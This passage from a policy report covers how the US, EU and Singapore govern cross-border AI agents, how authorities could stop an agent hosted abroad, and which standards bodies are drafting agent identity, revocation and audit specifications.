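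The US bill comes closest to a complete system for delegated permissions, but it covers only large platforms. The EU's duties depend on what a system is for, so a purchasing agent could spend millions without being high-risk, while an agent that sorts applications for a single job would be subject to all the high-risk duties. Singapore's advice covers both kinds of agent, but it is voluntary.

None of the three would require the second US company to give the seller in Singapore its record of the 10:04 order. They also do not require companies to keep a complete delegation chain that an outsider could check.

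### Stopping an agent hosted abroad

Suppose the second US company also offers German employers an agent that sorts job applications. In 2028, a German authority finds that the agent rejects people because of their ethnic origin. The agent is a high-risk system, so the authority has powers under the AI Act, but the agent runs in a US data centre. International law does not allow German officials to shut down a computer in the United States without US consent, even over the internet. They have to work through people and companies they can enforce orders against.

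The authority can start with the company's local representative. Article 22 requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a high-risk system there. The representative must supply documents and any logs that the provider controls, and must cooperate in reducing risks. But it may be a small firm that has no technical access to the agent and can only pass on an order to stop. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and inform the authorities, which could leave the authority without a local contact when it needs one.

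The authority can also order the provider to take the system off the market. In the AI Act, "withdrawal" stops a system in the supply chain from reaching new customers, but on its own would leave existing customers' agents running. "Recall" includes disabling a system that customers already have. The provider may get up to 15 working days to comply. In those three weeks, an agent that sorted one application a minute could process more than 30,000.

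If the provider ignores the order, the authority can order the German employers that use the agent to stop using it. They are deployers with offices and assets in Germany, so an order against them is much easier to enforce. This is probably the authority's best option, but it would not work if the users were also abroad, for example if criminals in another country used an agent to defraud people in Germany.

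Deregistration, the method in the US bill, works through the platforms that an agent uses. If the FTC deregistered a German provider of shopping agents, the provider could no longer lawfully use the special interfaces of large US platforms. Under the June draft, however, a platform "may" block an unregistered provider's agents but does not have to. A platform that profits from the agents' purchases might be slow to block them. The system does not cover smaller shops, or agents that use a customer's ordinary login without the platform noticing.

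Authorities can also pressure the companies an agent depends on. If a US cloud company has a German subsidiary, the authority can order the subsidiary to stop hosting the agent. But the subsidiary may not control the US data centre, and the operator could move the agent to another host within hours. Closing the operator's whole account might also stop its other agents, including those that buy parts for the manufacturer. An agent that runs on its user's own computer has no hosting company to pressure.

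Courts in different countries may disagree about such orders. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A US federal court then blocked its enforcement in the United States. A cloud company could likewise receive an order from one country that a court in another refuses to enforce.

Banks and card networks can refuse to process an agent's payments. This may work well against an agent that pays immediately, but not in the Singapore purchase, where the seller invoices after shipping. A bank often cannot tell whether a person or an agent ordered a payment, so it might have to block the customer's whole account. In the job application case, employers could stop paying the US company, but the agent would continue until the company switched it off.

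The remaining option is to ask the US authorities for help. They can act only under US law, which may not prohibit what the agent is doing in Germany. For criminal cases, the two countries have a treaty on legal assistance, but requests often take months. Both have joined the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, whose members keep contact points open around the clock and can quickly order companies to preserve data, which protects evidence but does not stop the agent. The German authority could instead fine the company, but US courts traditionally do not enforce foreign penalties, so a company without assets in the EU may never pay.

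Most of these methods also require the authority to know who runs the agent. If the operator were anonymous, the authority could do little except have local services block the agent's accounts and internet addresses.

A standard could give authorities a faster way to stop an agent by defining a signed stop notice that relying parties' software can read. For example, a German authority would publish the agent's identifier in a notice, and services in Germany would refuse the agent's requests within minutes. Each authority would command only the services in its own country, so nobody would have to enforce a foreign order. Services abroad could also choose to follow the notice.

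A government could easily abuse such a system to shut out foreign competitors or to silence an agent that worked for its critics. Each notice should therefore state its legal basis, expire after a short time unless the authority renews it, and be open to appeal. The US bill's rules on refusals by platforms, which require reasons and allow a review, would be a useful starting point.

### Whether states must prevent harm in other countries

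A government that receives a request for help may have a duty to act. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, argues that states have a duty under international law to prevent AI agents from causing cross-border harm.

This argument rests on two rulings from the 1940s. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a privately run Canadian smelter had caused in the United States. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, though nobody had proved that Albania laid them. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Canada and Albania were responsible because they had a duty to prevent the harm or to warn of it.

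If a government knew that agents in data centres on its territory were attacking hospitals abroad, the rule would require it to take reasonable steps to stop them. This would be valuable because that government is often the only one that can force a hosting company to switch off the computers. The rule would also make it harder for operators to find a safe haven, and it would not require a new treaty.

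The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a state that tries and fails has not necessarily broken it. The duty applies only if the state knows of the danger or has good reason to know. A precise request from the victim's government is a better source of that knowledge than monitoring every program in the state's data centres, which would be expensive and would invade the privacy of everyone who uses them. If a standard defined what such a request should contain, a government that received one could hardly claim that it had not known of the danger.

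Most harm caused by agents would probably be too minor for the rule to apply. An attack on hospitals could violate another state's rights, but an unwanted order for 38,000 euros is a matter for the buyer and the seller. It may also be unclear which state has to act if the operator is in one country, the computers are in another and the model's developer is in a third. One answer is that each state must do what it can, but each may then wait for the others to act.

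Governments also disagree about whether the duty applies online. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries adopted a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts involving information technology. Some governments still do not accept this as binding law.

Even if the duty is binding, private companies generally cannot enforce it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The supplier in Singapore whose website a sub-agent took offline would have to persuade its own government to raise the matter with the United States.

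## Who is writing the standards

Warner's bill would require a way to tell platforms promptly that a customer has withdrawn consent, but it would leave the technical standard to NIST. Several other bodies are drafting texts on AI agents. They can define the message that announces the manufacturer's withdrawal and how quickly the seller's software must act on it, but they can't decide whether the manufacturer owes 38,000 euros for an order that arrived between the withdrawal and the software's response.

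| Body | Who decides | Effect of its texts | Most relevant text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A US government agency | Some bind federal agencies, the rest are advice | A concept paper on agent identity |
| ITU | Governments, with companies helping to draft | Voluntary | 25 work items on agents |
| IETF | Anyone who takes part, by rough consensus | Voluntary | AIMS, a draft on combining existing protocols |
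| OpenID Foundation | Its member organisations and individuals | Voluntary | The Shared Signals Framework, final since 2025 |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Voluntary | ISO/IEC 24970 on event logging, a final draft in June 2026 |
| CEN and CENELEC | European national standards bodies | Voluntary, but EU law can reward compliance | A companion draft on logging |

### NIST's laboratory project

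In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues list existing standards to try out on agents, including OAuth, SPIFFE, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and SCIM. SCIM is a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, and could help a company remove an agent's identity from all its systems at once.

NIST would use commercial products to build a working example in its laboratory and publish a guide for other organisations to follow. The paper also asked readers how to revoke agents' keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie that action to a person's approval. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November. The announcement still refers to the project as a planned one.

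On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post that Booth wrote with three colleagues. The post imposes no requirements, but it can influence what companies build before the guide appears. The first project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so the seller in Singapore may have to wait for a later project that covers agents dealing with the public.

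NIST also runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it announced in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security, and aims to strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies.

### The ITU's 25 work items

ITU recommendations are voluntary, but some, such as the X.509 certificate format, are used worldwide. Study Group 17, which is responsible for security, told the IETF in June 2026 that it had 25 work items on agents, including 17 started that month (ITU-T, *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI*, 2026).

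The group had not approved any of the 25 items. One, on security requirements for AI systems in general, had reached the stage where governments are consulted before approval. Others deal with agents in public health services, agents in mobile networks and the weaknesses of OpenClaw. The item most relevant to a cross-border purchase would set security requirements for identifying agents from different vendors and jurisdictions, including "consistent revocation and recovery".

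The study group also created a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents, called FG-TIDA, which is open to people from outside the ITU. It cannot adopt standards, but it prepares reports for Study Group 17, which can turn them into recommendations. The focus group was due to launch in July and hold its first meeting in the autumn.

The ITU's remit for the focus group excluded agent protocols, AI governance, and digital ID and its content, which the ITU considers a national matter. The group could therefore describe how a seller in Singapore finds and checks a German company's trust anchor, but it could not write the protocol that carries the manufacturer's withdrawal or tell Germany what its official digital identities must contain.

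The limits may be hard to apply. The ITU's examples of possible work include the properties a delegated permission should have, which is close to protocol design, and who is accountable when people oversee agents, which is close to governance. The group's terms also bar work that an ITU study group is already doing, and leave the two chairs to settle each case.

### What the IETF has adopted and what it has only discussed

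Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. A working group must adopt the draft before it becomes the group's work, and the IETF's leadership must approve the final text. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) stresses that discussion in a working group does not make a proposal a standard.

The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) has passed the first of these steps. It began in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an individual draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026), who work for Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud business and Zscaler. The draft explains how to apply OAuth and the WIMSE group's work to agents, without defining a new protocol. The WIMSE group has since taken over the draft. In February it was meant to become an informational document, a category the IETF uses for explanations and advice, not standards.

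Another working group's charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers how a client learns what an agent offers and how to reach it. The group's work could help the purchasing agent find a seller's agent, but the seller would still need to check the purchasing agent's permission.

Supporters of a third effort, on communication between agents, asked the IETF to form a working group in July 2026. Their example was a traveller who tells an agent to cancel a hotel but keep the flight, so that a partial cancellation has to pass through several companies. Draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record a show of hands.

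| Question to the room | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

The participants wanted a group, but not with the proposed scope. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until someone had shown that agents can safely pass around complicated authorisation information. Two other speakers raised problems that a cross-border standard must address. Pamela Dingle said that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that credentials expire, so audit records are of little use unless they can be traced to a lasting owner.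 He asked whether the group would treat such ownership as a gap or assume that someone else was handling it. The show of hands was not binding, and the organisers planned to continue on a mailing list.

### The auditing proposal

On 22 May, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session for *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal to standardise records of what agents did. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the public history does not include a reason.

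The IETF held a session on the subject at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and a draft charter. Speakers covered three uses: a private user's agent, agents that set up cloud services for a company, and audits of spoken and written conversations. The session was to end with questions to the attendees, but the IETF does not appear to have published the result yet.

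Even if the proposal had received strong support, the IETF would still have to approve a charter for a working group, which could then write the proposed extensions to web requests and OAuth tokens. Until those extensions become a standard, the seller and the two US companies would have to agree on their own format for records.

### The OpenID Foundation, ISO and the European bodies

The OpenID Foundation can finish a specification without governments' consent, and it already has one for sending notices that permission has been withdrawn. It also offers tests that developers can use to show that their products follow some of its specifications. Companies that have never worked together can then have some confidence that their software will process each other's messages correctly.

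ISO and IEC move more slowly because national standards bodies have to vote on their texts. CEN and CENELEC write European standards at the Commission's request, including those for the AI Act. These standards can specify how to meet a legal duty, but legislators set the duty, so a logging standard cannot extend the Act's duties to the purchasing agent.

### Whether agents need new protocols

Supporters of AIMS think that the necessary standards mostly exist. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by people behind the draft, says that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." It complains that new proposals for agent identity keep reinventing token formats and credential management. It treats an agent as a workload, like the programs that data centres already identify by the thousand. Reusing existing standards also saves work for the seller in Singapore, whose software probably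 supports OAuth already, and engineers have had years to find the flaws in them.

Dick Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth standard, has proposed a separate protocol called AAuth. At the July session, he argued that the word "session" suggests a connection between two parties and may be too narrow for agents. AAuth uses a "mission", which groups many interactions that serve the same goal. The purchasing agent's search, its three sub-agents and their orders could all belong to one mission. Kathleen Moriarty said at the same session that people had found OAuth a poor fit.

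A different proposal, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, is also called AAuth. It would extend OAuth for agents that people reach by phone or text message, where the usual login page is not available. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that the two groups chose the name independently. Hardt's version is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. A contract that required "support for AAuth" would have to specify which one.

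Much of the disagreement depends on how far agents differ from other programs. If a company knows in advance which services a program will use, it can register the program with each of them. But an agent may find a new supplier while it works, and having to register first would delay the purchase. OAuth's supporters are working on this problem too. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Campbell and colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere (2026) propose that a service decide once to trust an agent platform and then accept unfamiliar agents from that platform.

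A mission is useful for grouping records and stopping related work, but it should not replace a permission. Ted Hardie pointed out in July that a token showing that a request belongs to a mission differs from one that authorises an action. The seller in Singapore needs the second kind. It also needs a delegation chain it can verify, which ordinary OAuth doesn't provide. Adding such a chain to OAuth seems the better first step, because sellers could adopt it without replacing their systems. If the additions become too complicated for small sellers to implement correctly, the case for a new protocol will be stronger.

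The owners of existing agent protocols have so far chosen to extend them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six changes to how MCP uses OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Suppose one of these bodies publishes a rule that a seller must refuse an agent's order if the seller's revocation list was signed more than 15 minutes earlier. Nobody has to follow the rule at first, but there are several ways to make it hard to ignore.

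**Citation in law.** Under the AI Act, the Commission can publish a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal. A high-risk system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in another way, but they have to show that it works. For the 15-minute rule to gain this kind of force, a law would first have to require checks for withdrawals.

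The EU's regulation on standardisation counts only ISO, IEC and the ITU as international standards bodies, which leaves out the IETF. The Commission can still approve other specifications for use in public purchasing, as it did in 2014 for IPv6, an IETF protocol. It could approve an IETF text on agents in the same way, or a European body could write a standard that refers to that text.

A government can refuse to buy purchasing agents that don't support the rule. Developers usually prefer to maintain one version of a product, so private customers may get support for it too. The refusal affects companies that sell agents to governments, but not a parts seller with no government customers.

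**Contracts.** The manufacturer and the seller can agree on the rule, or a trading platform can require it of all its members. A contract works across borders and can also settle the legal effect, but it does not bind outsiders.

Payment card networks write rules that can change who bears a loss. From October 2015, US shops that could not read chip cards generally had to bear the cost of certain counterfeit-card frauds, which gave them a reason to buy new terminals. A network could similarly make a shop bear the cost of an agent's purchase if the shop had not checked whether the agent's authority had been withdrawn. Such a rule would reach shops in many countries within a few years, but not the seller in the example, which sends an invoice instead of taking a card payment.

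**Certification.** An independent laboratory can test whether a seller's software refuses outdated lists, and buyers or insurers can ask for the certificate. The test shows only how the software behaved that day. If the seller later raises the maximum age of an accepted list from 15 minutes to 15 hours, the certificate will be wrong until the next inspection.

For purchases between companies, contracts seem the most practical place to start, because the parties don't need to wait for a legislature. But large buyers and platforms will write most of these contracts, so a small seller may have to accept whatever period they choose.

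### The cost of overlapping drafts

*Agent authorization, on the record*, an unfinished public dataset by Brennenstuhl, lists 41 specifications behind agent authorisation and 67 relations between them. Some of the specifications build on others, so the number alone is not proof of duplication.

One subgroup of the ITU-T's Study Group 17 has six work items on identity that cover agents, two of them on decentralised identity. In its letter, the ITU-T asked the IETF to prepare a table matching IETF work to the ITU's items, and to cooperate on a common set of identity standards for agents and people. At the IETF's July session, the study group's chair, Arnaud Taddei, asked engineers not to redefine identity work that others were already doing.

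Extending existing protocols doesn't prevent overlap either. OAuth already has a method for tying a token to a key, and in September the OAuth group discussed a second one that uses a different kind of signature.

Some duplication is useful while nobody knows which design works. Grace Rachmany made a similar point in July, saying that what others called fragmentation could also be early experimentation. Duplication does more harm once companies deploy the designs. If the manufacturer's server sends withdrawal notices in one format and the seller's software reads another, the seller may keep accepting orders after a withdrawal, even though both companies comply with a standard. The standards bodies could limit this harm by agreeing early on a few shared elements, such as how to identify the withdrawn permission and the time of withdrawal, while competing on the rest.

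### Adoption led by a few companies

Companies created widely used agent protocols before the standards bodies took up the subject. Anthropic created MCP and Google created Agent2Agent (A2A). *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) reports that both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. At the IETF's July session, Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind these protocols would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. The minutes record no direct answer, though someone from MCP had proposed changes to the group's charter.

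Letting developers lead has advantages, because they know what their agents do and can test an idea on real users within weeks. Standards bodies, by contrast, may write standards that protect no one because nobody implements them. In the IETF's show of hands, more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the protocols.

But companies tend to solve their own problems first. Campbell's proposal, for example, would make it easier for agents from a large platform to enter other companies' systems. It covers agents that act on their own behalf and leaves access for agents acting for a user to other mechanisms. A seller that adopted only this proposal would know which platform vouched for the agent, but not which customer would pay. The proposal would also put small operators at a disadvantage, as any list of trusted platforms does.

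Open membership helps only partly, because a parts seller cannot send an engineer to meetings in Vienna and San Francisco. Trade associations could take part on behalf of small sellers. Standards bodies could also require a draft to work for at least one small, independent operator before they approve it.

### Rival national blocs

If China, the European Union and the United States each adopted their own protocol, the manufacturer's agent might need a different one for every market. The IETF's documents show little sign of such a split so far. Engineers from Alibaba, China Mobile, Cisco, Huawei and Nokia jointly presented the proposal on agent communication. The main objections were about its scope and its overlap with existing work.

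Rivalry is more visible in the choice of institution. Governments have a formal role in the ITU, while companies' engineers do most of the work at the IETF, so a government that wants more control has a reason to prefer the ITU. US leadership is a stated goal of NIST's initiative. Still, the ITU and IETF are in regular contact and have shared work successfully before. The ITU wrote the X.509 certificate format, and the IETF wrote the rules for using it on the internet.

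A split is more likely over whose credentials are accepted. The ITU's focus group has to respect national choices about digital identity. Two countries could use the same token format and revocation list but refuse credentials from each other's issuers. The seller's software in Singapore would then be able to read the manufacturer's permission but would reject it because the issuer was German.
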